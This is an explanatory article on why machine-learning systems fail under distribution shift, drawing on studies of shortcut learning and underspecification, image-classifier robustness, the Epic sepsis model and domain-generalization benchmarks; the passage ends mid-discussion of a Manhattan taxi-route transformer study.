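# How AI systems fail outside their training conditions, and how to plan for it

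## What it means to be outside the training distribution

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in use are built with machine learning. Developers collect examples of a task, such as recognising pedestrians or answering questions, and run a procedure that adjusts a program until its outputs match the examples, instead of writing rules for the task themselves. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the examples cover and how often each occurs. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training situations and those the system encounters in use. *Out-of-distribution inputs* are inputs that the training distribution contains rarely or never, such as a flooded street for a driverless car or a familiar puzzle in an unfamiliar format for a language model. A system that does very well on ordinary inputs can do badly on these.

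### Fitting a system to examples

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can be built around a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The training procedure runs a photograph with a known answer through the network, computes a *loss* (a number that grows as the output gets worse) and nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the average loss on the training photographs is small, which is the procedure's only goal. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from a Berlin company, points out that a tester who finds a cat labelled as a dog has no faulty line of code to correct, because nobody knows what the individual parameters mean. Some errors will always remain, so testers need to know how often they occur.

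Developers usually estimate how well a system will perform by setting aside a random portion of their examples, keeping it out of the training, and counting the system's errors on it afterwards. This works if the set-aside examples resemble the data the system will later be used on, but sometimes they don't. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it collected samples from university students instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. It would have scored just as well on a random set-aside portion of the same samples, but that score would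 have indicated very little about its accuracy on real patients.

Even when every test case is realistic, the measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about three dogs to four cats, the true accuracy is 90.7%. The proposed remedy is to assign a probability to each part of the operating conditions and draw test cases in proportion. This works if the frequencies are known, but those of rare events are often the least certain.

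### Expected error and the three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct answer and $P(x,y)$ for the probability that the pair turns up. Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the loss when the system $f$ receives $x$; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error is

$$R_P(f)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

which weights the error in each situation by how often that situation occurs. (For continuous inputs the sum becomes an integral.) A test estimates this quantity by a plain average over $n$ cases, and the estimate settles on $R_P(f)$ as $n$ grows only if the cases come from $P$. So "the error rate of the system" is an incomplete phrase until someone states the $P$. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same argument about deployed AI in general: the users, environments and conditions behind a measurement belong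 to the claim itself and are no mere footnote to it.

The joint probability factors in two ways, $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ and $P(y)P(x\mid y)$, and the textbook definitions of the three kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, $P(x)$, while the relation between inputs and answers, $P(y\mid x)$, stays fixed. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but it looks unlike any image in the training set.

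*Label shift* is a change in how common each outcome is, $P(y)$, while the way each outcome looks, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. For example, a diagnostic program trained on summer patients will see far more influenza in January, though the disease causes the same symptoms. The two testers created a label shift themselves by using different mixes of cats and dogs.

*Concept shift* is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, so the right answer for the same input changes. For example, Americans use different words for a soft drink in different parts of the country, so a translation program that uses one region's word will be wrong in another.

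Developers can sometimes correct for covariate shift by giving each training example a weight $\beta(x)=p(x)/q(x)$, where $q$ is its probability in training and $p$ is its probability in use. If snow makes up 1% of the training images and 10% of the images in use, each snow image gets a weight of ten. If the training set has no snow at all, then $q(x)=0$ and no weighting will help. Concept shift can be worse because it may be impossible to detect from the inputs. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case in which all the labels swap overnight, so that every "cat" becomes a "dog", while the photographs stay the same.

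Real changes are seldom this clear-cut. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge is closed, which may change both the sensor readings and the kinds of object the car has to recognise. Researchers also disagree about what counts as out-of-distribution. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers use the term only for inputs from an entirely new class, while others include changes of style or context. The wider definition suits safety work better, because a car can hit a pedestrian in heavy fog as easily as it can hit a type of vehicle missing from its training data.

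### How an average hides rare situations

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system errs in 0.1% of ordinary situations and in 30% of rare ones, and that rare situations are 0.1% of the total. Its overall error is

$$0.999\times 0.001+0.001\times 0.30\approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. Now a storm floods part of a city, and rare situations become 10% of what the system meets:

$$0.90\times 0.001+0.10\times 0.30=0.0309.$$

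The overall error is now about 3.1%, roughly 24 times what it was. The system and its error rate within each group are unchanged, and only the proportions of the two groups are different. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as *sub-population shift*, in which the same groups $p_i(x,y)$ are mixed in proportions $\beta_i$ instead of the original $\alpha_i$.

A test in normal conditions gives little warning of failures in rare situations. Out of 10,000 randomly chosen cases, about ten would be rare, and the tester would expect about 13 errors, three of them in rare situations. If the system failed in every rare situation, the expected total would rise to only about 20, an error rate of 0.2%, which would still look excellent. A test of 1,000 cases has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no rare situations. An operator who wants to know how the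 system will perform in a flood has to test it on floods and report that result separately.

### Brittleness, and an argument against the word

Engineers call a component *brittle* if it performs well within some range of conditions and poorly outside it. People often call AI brittle, but *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues that neither part of this definition fits neural networks well.

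Even within their training distribution, image classifiers fail too often to count as "highly functioning" by the standards used for safety-critical systems. Those standards set rough limits on failure rates. In aviation, the limits range from one failure in a thousand hours for the least critical functions to one in a billion for the most critical. The car industry's most lenient limit is one in a million hours. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, the best classifiers of 2020 put the right label first in somewhat under 90% of cases and among their top five guesses in somewhat under 100%. Both measures imply more than one error per hundred images, even though the test images came from the same collection as the training data. A classifier that handles ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even the least strict aviation limit.

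As Lohn acknowledges, the comparison is a little harsh. The standards apply to whole functions, and engineers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts by adding backups or a person who can step in. One misread video frame does not crash a car. But the gap spans several orders of magnitude, and backups close it only if they fail independently of one another.

The second consideration is performance beyond the training range. Lohn took a thousand ImageNet images and degraded them in ten ways (three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large blocked patch, and many small ones), each at ten strengths. Five networks that were standard at the time then classified the images without any retraining. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, though the curves had different shapes. Under one kind of blur, it fell steadily and then levelled off well above chance. Many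 small blocked patches, a crude stand-in for snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. Two of the five networks held up well against changes in brightness and a different two against noise, but none was best throughout.

To compare AI with people, Lohn used published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system. The results are word error rates, the percentage of words transcribed incorrectly.

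| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reading (LibriSpeech "clean") | 5.15 | 5.83 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94 | 4.85 |
| Indian accents | 22.89 | 22.15 |
| Real background noise | 21.59 | 11.84 |
| Simulated background noise | 42.55 | 31.33 |

Lohn interprets this as a gradual decline about as large as the human one. That seems generous, because the machine's error rate roughly quadruples between clear reading and real noise, while the human rate doubles. Lohn also acknowledges that the training data may have contained similar accents and noise, in which case some of these recordings were not out-of-distribution.

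The word "gradual" needs two further qualifications. Average accuracy over a thousand images can fall smoothly even if each image flips from right to wrong at one sharp level of blur, and a passenger in a car is exposed to the single case. Blur also comes in degrees because the experimenter increases it that way, but some departures, such as a police officer waving traffic down the wrong side of the road, have no such scale. The finding is still a useful correction to the usual picture of a safe zone with a cliff at its edge. For any kind of departure from the training distribution, one has to ask how often it happens and how high the error is when it does, which are the same two quantities, weight and error rate, used in the flood calculation. Lohn suggested that certifiers set required performance at several distances, from in-distribution to "very far" out.

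### Changed conditions, ordinary errors and attacks

Not every mistake by an AI system is a failure of this kind. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, divides the cases a deployed system encounters into those similar to its test cases, those that differ from them, and those that someone has deliberately worded to make the system fail. An *ordinary error*, such as a classifier labeling a well-lit cat as a dog, falls in the first group, and a well-made test predicts the rate of such errors. Failures under *changed conditions* fall in the second group, and the same test does not predict them because it samples from the wrong $P$.

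A deliberate *attack* differs from both because an opponent picks the input. The opponent can use an input every time that would occur by chance only once in a billion times, so average performance across natural situations does not predict performance under attack. Attack inputs are technically out-of-distribution, but Lohn treats defence against them as a partly separate matter. People don't call cars brittle because someone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid. The concern here is mainly with natural conditions such as snow, which do not adapt to defeat a classifier.

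Faulty equipment is a borderline case of distribution shift. Hodge and colleagues count a blurred camera or a temperature reading in the wrong units as a cause of covariate shift, because the network receives inputs unlike those in its training data, whatever the reason. For planning, that is probably the right way to classify it.

### Operating limits and what takes over beyond them

Makers of automated vehicles formally state where a system may work by defining its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which it is approved to operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) adopts the definition from the vehicle-engineering standard SAE J3016, which mentions environment, geography, time of day, and features of traffic and road. The operational design domain describes how people intend the system to be used, so it may differ from the training distribution, which describes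 data.

A system can operate within its approved limits and still meet inputs outside its training distribution. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the network may not learn it if only a few training images show it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that appears often enough in the data, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. In the last two cases, the car is within its approved limits but cannot read the sign.

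*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI systems in general. Such a domain is harder to define for a chatbot than for a car. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes that what a user types next depends on the user's choices, the model's earlier replies and the interface's design, and that writing down a mathematical distribution is no evidence that future conversations will follow it.

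A *fallback* is the simpler system, safe manoeuvre or person that takes over when a system cannot do its task. For vehicles, the standards wording in Standardland's *fallback* entry lists two triggers, leaving the operational design domain and a failure of the driving system. Either a human driver then takes over or the vehicle automatically moves to a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop. A *contingency plan* is a broader, rehearsed procedure that an organisation prepares so it can continue or stop safely when a system fails. *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, a collection of AI failures by the American research organisation MITRE, includes a case of a missing fallback. When the battery died in early "smart" thermostats, houses went very cold, and the makers added protection only in later versions.

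The sections below follow the order in which a failure outside the training distribution unfolds, starting with the gap in training. Sooner or later a system meets conditions its training didn't cover, whether it is a classifier, a language model or a driverless taxi at a closed road. It may or may not detect that the conditions are unfamiliar. It then carries on, stops or calls for help, perhaps at the same moment as hundreds of other systems. People take over if enough of them are available and still in practice, and the organisation that uses the system keeps working if it has planned for the failure.

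## Why trained systems fail when conditions change, and by how much

Training lowers the average loss on a set of examples, so a system comes to depend on anything in those examples that predicts the answer, even if it doesn't predict the answer elsewhere. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network that responds to grass will label them correctly but fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a *shortcut*, a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but badly on data that differs.

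### How training arrives at a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these pictures correctly, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location. The network learned the location rule. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when location no longer indicated the shape. Most people would call shape the right rule, but the other two fit the training pictures equally well.

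A random held-out test detects rules that only memorise the training pictures, but all three rules above pass it because the held-out pictures have the same layout. Telling these rules apart requires test pictures that differ from the training pictures in some chosen way, and each such test reveals only the shortcuts that fail under that change. For example, randomising the size of the shapes would make the pixel-counting rule fail, but the location rule would still score perfectly.

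The three rules in the toy example are equally accurate in training, but a shortcut can also be more accurate there than the sound rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system must choose between two equally common classes. A sound feature matches the correct label 85% of the time everywhere, while a shortcut matches it 95% of the time in the training conditions and 20% of the time after conditions change. If the system can use only one feature, training will select the shortcut because it makes fewer errors. Accuracy will be 95% in training and about 95% on any random held-out test. After the change, it will fall to 20%, which is worse than guessing at random, whereas the sound feature would have kept it at 85%.

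Letting the system use both features makes no difference here. If their errors are independent, the best way to combine the features is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.94$ for the shortcut and $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx 1.73$ for the sound feature. The shortcut has the greater weight, so it decides every disagreement, and the combined rule gives the same answers as the shortcut alone. In training, the features disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the shortcut is right in 77% of those. After the change, they disagree in 71% of cases, and the shortcut is right in only 4% of those. Real networks combine many features of varying strength, so the sound ones usually keep some influence and make the decline less extreme.

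More data of the same kind leaves both error rates where they were. Geirhos and colleagues make this point about large image collections, which still contain systematic biases after growing by orders of magnitude, partly because the biases are real: cows do mostly stand on grass. What matters is the mix. If a share $s$ of the training examples comes from the changed conditions, the shortcut's accuracy in training is

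$$0.95(1-s)+0.20s=0.95-0.75s,$$

which drops below 0.85 only when $s$ exceeds about 13%. Rare conditions make up far less of a typical training set than that.

Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token that staff placed in the picture. Some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others, so the classifier could use the hospital to guess fairly well with little information about the lungs.

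### Equal test scores, different behaviour

When a shortcut improves the training score, the problem is in the data, and retraining the same system would reproduce the shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this a structural failure in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, so the best possible score on that data requires using the ink.

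*Underspecification* is a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different systems with equally good test scores, so that which one the developer gets is arbitrary. In the notation of the previous section, these systems form a set $\mathcal{F}^*$, and each has an expected error $R_P(f)$ on the training distribution $P$ that is close to the lowest attainable. Their errors $R_Q(f)$ under another distribution $Q$ may differ widely, and the developer cannot choose among them by testing on data from $P$.

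The simplest case that D'Amour and colleagues work through involves no neural network. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a patient is infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\left(\beta-\frac{1}{D}\right)I.$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta-1/D$. For example, $\beta=0.3$ per day with $D=10$ days and $\beta=0.7$ per day with $D=2$ days (invented numbers) both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. In the first case, an early patient infects three other people on average, and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. In the second, an early patient infects 1.4 others on average, and under 5% of the population is infected at the peak.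 When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by the usual step-by-step procedure, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

They then looked for the same thing in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested all the copies on artificially degraded ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

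| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but the spread in their scores was about twenty times as large on pixelated images. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on degraded ones. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of ObjectNet images.

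Average accuracy on pixelated images drops by 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies is only 2.4 points, so the choice of seed explains very little of the decline. D'Amour and colleagues say that changing seeds explores only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$ and probably understates how much equally good systems can differ. Even so, the table supports the modest claim that retraining a system can change its behaviour in unusual conditions while its test score stays the same, so anyone who depends on that behaviour has to test it again after each retraining.

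Other applications gave similar results. Ten copies of a program that detects eye disease in diabetics differed more on pictures from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test, although there were only 287 such pictures. A hundred versions of a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation between their treatment of professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some relied on gender stereotypes about twice as heavily as others. The clearest case may be the 1,000 formulas that D'Amour and colleagues built to predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Each formula used different members of groups of almost interchangeable genetic variants. The formulas performed about equally well on British people, but their ranking on British people had a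 correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people of other backgrounds.

### How much accuracy image classifiers lose

Degraded pictures are an artificial change, but models can also be tested on new pictures that nobody has tried to make difficult. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a second ImageNet test as close to the first as possible. They took photographs uploaded in a similar period to the same website, Flickr, and had paid workers check the labels under the original instructions. The resulting test of 10,000 images is known as ImageNetV2.

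"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested image classifiers on a new set of images, collected by closely following the process used for the original ImageNet test set. Every classifier did worse on the new set, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2% accuracy, so its errors rose from about 17 to 28 per hundred images. AlexNet, an older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The same exercise with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, showed drops of 3 to 15 points.

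Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Chance is too small, since with 10,000 images it moves a score by about one point either way. Another possibility was that a decade of researchers had tuned their networks to the old test. In that case the newest networks should have gained on the old test and stood still on the new one. In fact the ranking hardly changed, and the scores lay close to a straight line:

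$$\text{new accuracy}\approx 1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2,$$

with both in per cent. Each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. That leaves a real difference between the two sets of images, and here the researchers found something rather unsettling. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the original accuracies returned almost exactly. A small change in how people select the pictures was enough to move the score by as much as several years of progress in the field had done.

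The networks in that study date from 2018 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The straight-line relationship between accuracy before and after a shift has turned out to be more general. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) tested a wide range of models and found strong correlations between the two accuracies on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and on a task of estimating an object's position. The correlation also held for satellite images and wildlife photographs from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real use. It held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some of the artificial degradations of CIFAR-10 and for tissue classification in the WILDS dataset Camelyon17.

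Recht's line is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that ordinary accuracy was almost no help in predicting accuracy on degraded images, because the two studies cover different ranges. The line connects networks whose ordinary accuracies are tens of points apart, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 differ by about a tenth of a point. A line like Recht's would predict a difference of about a tenth of a point after the shift, which is much smaller than the seed-to-seed variation of one or two points. A developer choosing between a mediocre classifier and an excellent one should generally expect the excellent one to be more accurate after a shift, but the ordinary score is little help in choosing between two excellent ones.

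A second limit is that the pattern Miller and colleagues found can't hold for all shifts, as the earlier worked example shows. Moving from the sound feature to the shortcut raises accuracy in training from 85% to 95% but lowers it after the change from 85% to 20%. Among systems that rely on the shortcut to different degrees, those that did better before the shift would do worse after it. The pattern probably holds where a change makes everything somewhat harder, and it should fail where a change breaks something that the best systems had learned to rely on.

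### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals learned about these problems from a system already in use. In sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a program that estimates every few minutes how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis. It uses a fairly simple statistical formula (a penalised logistic regression) to produce a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed the program from 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

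Epic reported an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model's scores at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the development data. The sample included 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

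Epic disputed the study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company called the set-up hypothetical and said the threshold was low and suited a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. Epic also said the program would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The threshold objection is weak, because a higher threshold would have reduced the alerts but missed more than 67% of the cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on any threshold. The point about the 183 patients is fair, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of them.

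Part of the gap between 0.63 and the company's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis, not from Michigan's patients. Karandeep Singh, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the public health authorities. Singh did not consider Epic's analysis wrong, only based on a different definition. Epic had built its program to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but hospitals wanted to detect it before doctors did.

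Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They calculated the program's performance on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They counted antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

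| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, a patient with an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the study. Signs of treatment came before the formal criteria in 85% of sepsis cases, so the middle row, which corresponds to the usual way of testing such a program, mostly includes scores recorded after clinicians had begun to act. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) attributes the fall in performance to the program "cribbing doctors' suspicions". This is the same kind of shortcut as the surgeons' ink. Some of the fall may instead be because less information is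 available early in a hospital stay, which would make any program do worse. But an AUROC below 0.5 shows no sign of useful early warning in this group of patients.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reported that Epic cited published work in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% and antibiotics arrived about 40 minutes sooner. Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes an independent study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, that found faster antibiotics and better outcomes with the warning system. These results don't refute the Michigan ones, because they measure treatment speed and patient outcomes rather than how accurately the model predicts sepsis. An alert that only reminds busy staff of what they already half suspect may still get a patient treated sooner, and a hospital could value it for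 that, but Epic had sold the model as a way to predict sepsis.

The program performed worse at some hospitals than at others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, with chance explaining almost none of the variation between sites. The program also behaved differently over time. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Many of the new patients were seriously ill with an infection that had not existed when Epic developed the program.

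Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model (an ensemble of decision trees) and a newer international definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth. For scores produced before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, it was still between 0.80 and 0.90. This is a large improvement on the old version, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients and whose performance had also varied widely between sites.

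The new version still needs a lot of local attention. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that used 37 when it needed 14 would miss many more patients than it expected. Even with the right threshold, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The program also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Their definition of sepsis includes only patients whom doctors eventually tested and treated, so the figures omit any case that everyone overlooked.

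Measured performance also depends on how one counts predictions. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead tested at each hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly test is closer to the situation of a nurse who responds to alerts as they come in. The researchers acknowledge that neither method is simply correct, but a hospital that has seen only the first result will be unprepared for the number of false alarms.

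By August 2025, according to Epic's figures, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Broader data and training for robustness

Developers can often remove a shortcut they know about. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons, because it responds to a pattern the same way anywhere in the picture. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that the first sepsis program probably failed partly because it used antibiotics as an input. Protecting a system against shortcuts that nobody has noticed is harder, and researchers have tried three main approaches.

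The most obvious remedy is to collect broader data. In the worked example, training favors the sound feature once more than 13% of the training examples come from the changed conditions. In D'Amour and colleagues' results, BiT, which had learned from a much bigger image collection than ResNet-50, scored 52% on ObjectNet where ResNet-50 scored 26%, and 56% on pixelated images where ResNet-50 scored 20%. BiT is also a larger network, so we can't credit the data with the whole difference. It still lost about 30 points or more on both tests, and its results still depended on the random seed.

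A second approach changes what training tries to achieve. Instead of the average error, the developer minimises the error of the group that the system serves worst:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the error of system $f$ on group $g$. Suppose 2% of the training examples in the worked example come from the changed conditions. Ordinary training still settles on the shortcut, whose overall accuracy is 93.5% against 85% for the sound feature. Training for the worst group compares the shortcut's 80% error in the changed conditions with the sound feature's 15% and picks the sound feature. The price is ten points of accuracy in ordinary conditions. Someone also has to know which groups matter and have examples of each, and with very few examples the network may simply memorise them. For a condition that is entirely missing from the training data, the method offers nothing directly.

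The third approach looks for features whose relation to the answer stays the same across several *environments*, such as different hospitals. Suppose the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time in one hospital and 90% in another, while the sound feature matches it 85% of the time in both. Minimising either the average error or the error in the worse hospital would select the shortcut, because it is more accurate in both. Only requiring a feature to work equally well in both hospitals would select the sound one. In principle, this requirement can protect against a third hospital where the shortcut fails completely, but it depends on the shortcut's accuracy varying among the hospitals in the training data. If the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time in both, the data contain no sign that it is a shortcut.

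Many papers reported gains from methods of this kind, but the gains were hard to compare because the papers used different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore introduced a common test, DomainBed, with nine algorithms, three procedures for choosing the final system, and seven datasets that each contain several environments. Ordinary training, when done carefully, matched the best results then available across all the datasets.

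Much of DomainBed's value lies in its controls. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021), which proposed a new method, started from the same ResNet-50 as its 18 competitors and used the same number of training steps and the same automated search for good settings. Even then, the published code and seeds did not reproduce the published results, because they led to different settings from the ones used in the original experiments.

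Given the DomainBed result, anyone who claims an improvement over ordinary training done well has the burden of proving it. The correlation that Miller and colleagues found may partly explain the result. If accuracy before and after most shifts moves together, a method that sacrifices ordinary accuracy will usually lose some accuracy after the shift too. But the result doesn't prove that special training methods are useless. It covers nine algorithms from 2020 or before, and such methods would have little chance to help on a benchmark whose shifts don't break a strong shortcut.

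Hospitals have adjusted the sepsis program to their own patients, but it is difficult to tell how much this helps. Tuttle and colleagues cite a study in which a locally trained second version had an AUROC of 0.89 per hospital stay and 0.84 per prediction. Their own study, without local training, found 0.86 and 0.62. They caution that the results are not directly comparable, because the other study used a model reweighted to fit the hospital system where the analysis took place. Epic also changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis, the inputs and the local adjustment between its first and second versions, so the improvement at the four health systems can't be credited to any one of these changes.

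Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose the final system. DomainBed sets aside 20% of the data from each training environment for validation. In the worked example, suppose a developer uses data set aside from the original conditions to compare a system that uses the shortcut with one that uses the sound feature. The first scores 95% and the second 85%, so the developer discards the system that would have kept working after the change. Setting aside an entire environment, such as all the patients of one hospital, can reverse that choice if the shortcut fails there.

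## Language models and other sequence models on unfamiliar tasks

The systems in the last section sort pictures or patients into classes. A *sequence model* instead takes a series of symbols, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. Language models such as GPT-4 are sequence models whose tokens are pieces of words, and people use them for almost any task that can be written as text. It is hard to tell which tasks are unfamiliar to them because their training data is enormous and mostly unpublished. Some researchers have therefore started with small sequence models in a world that the researchers know completely.

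### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to give driving directions in Manhattan. Each training example was a ride written as a sequence of symbols: the starting intersection, the destination, a series of moves such as "N" or "SW", and an end marker. The transformers never saw a map. The researchers built three sets of rides on a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. In the first set, 2.9 million rides followed the shortest route. In the second, 31 million followed routes that would be shortest if traffic slowed some of the streets ("noisy" shortest paths). In the third, 91 million moved through the streets at random.

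On trips that were not in the training data, all three models gave legal directions 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest. The researchers then added detours. At each move, there was a fixed chance that they would replace the model's choice with another legal move, either a random one or the one the model ranked lowest. The model then had to continue from the taxi's new position. The table gives the percentage of trips that were valid, with standard errors of up to five points.

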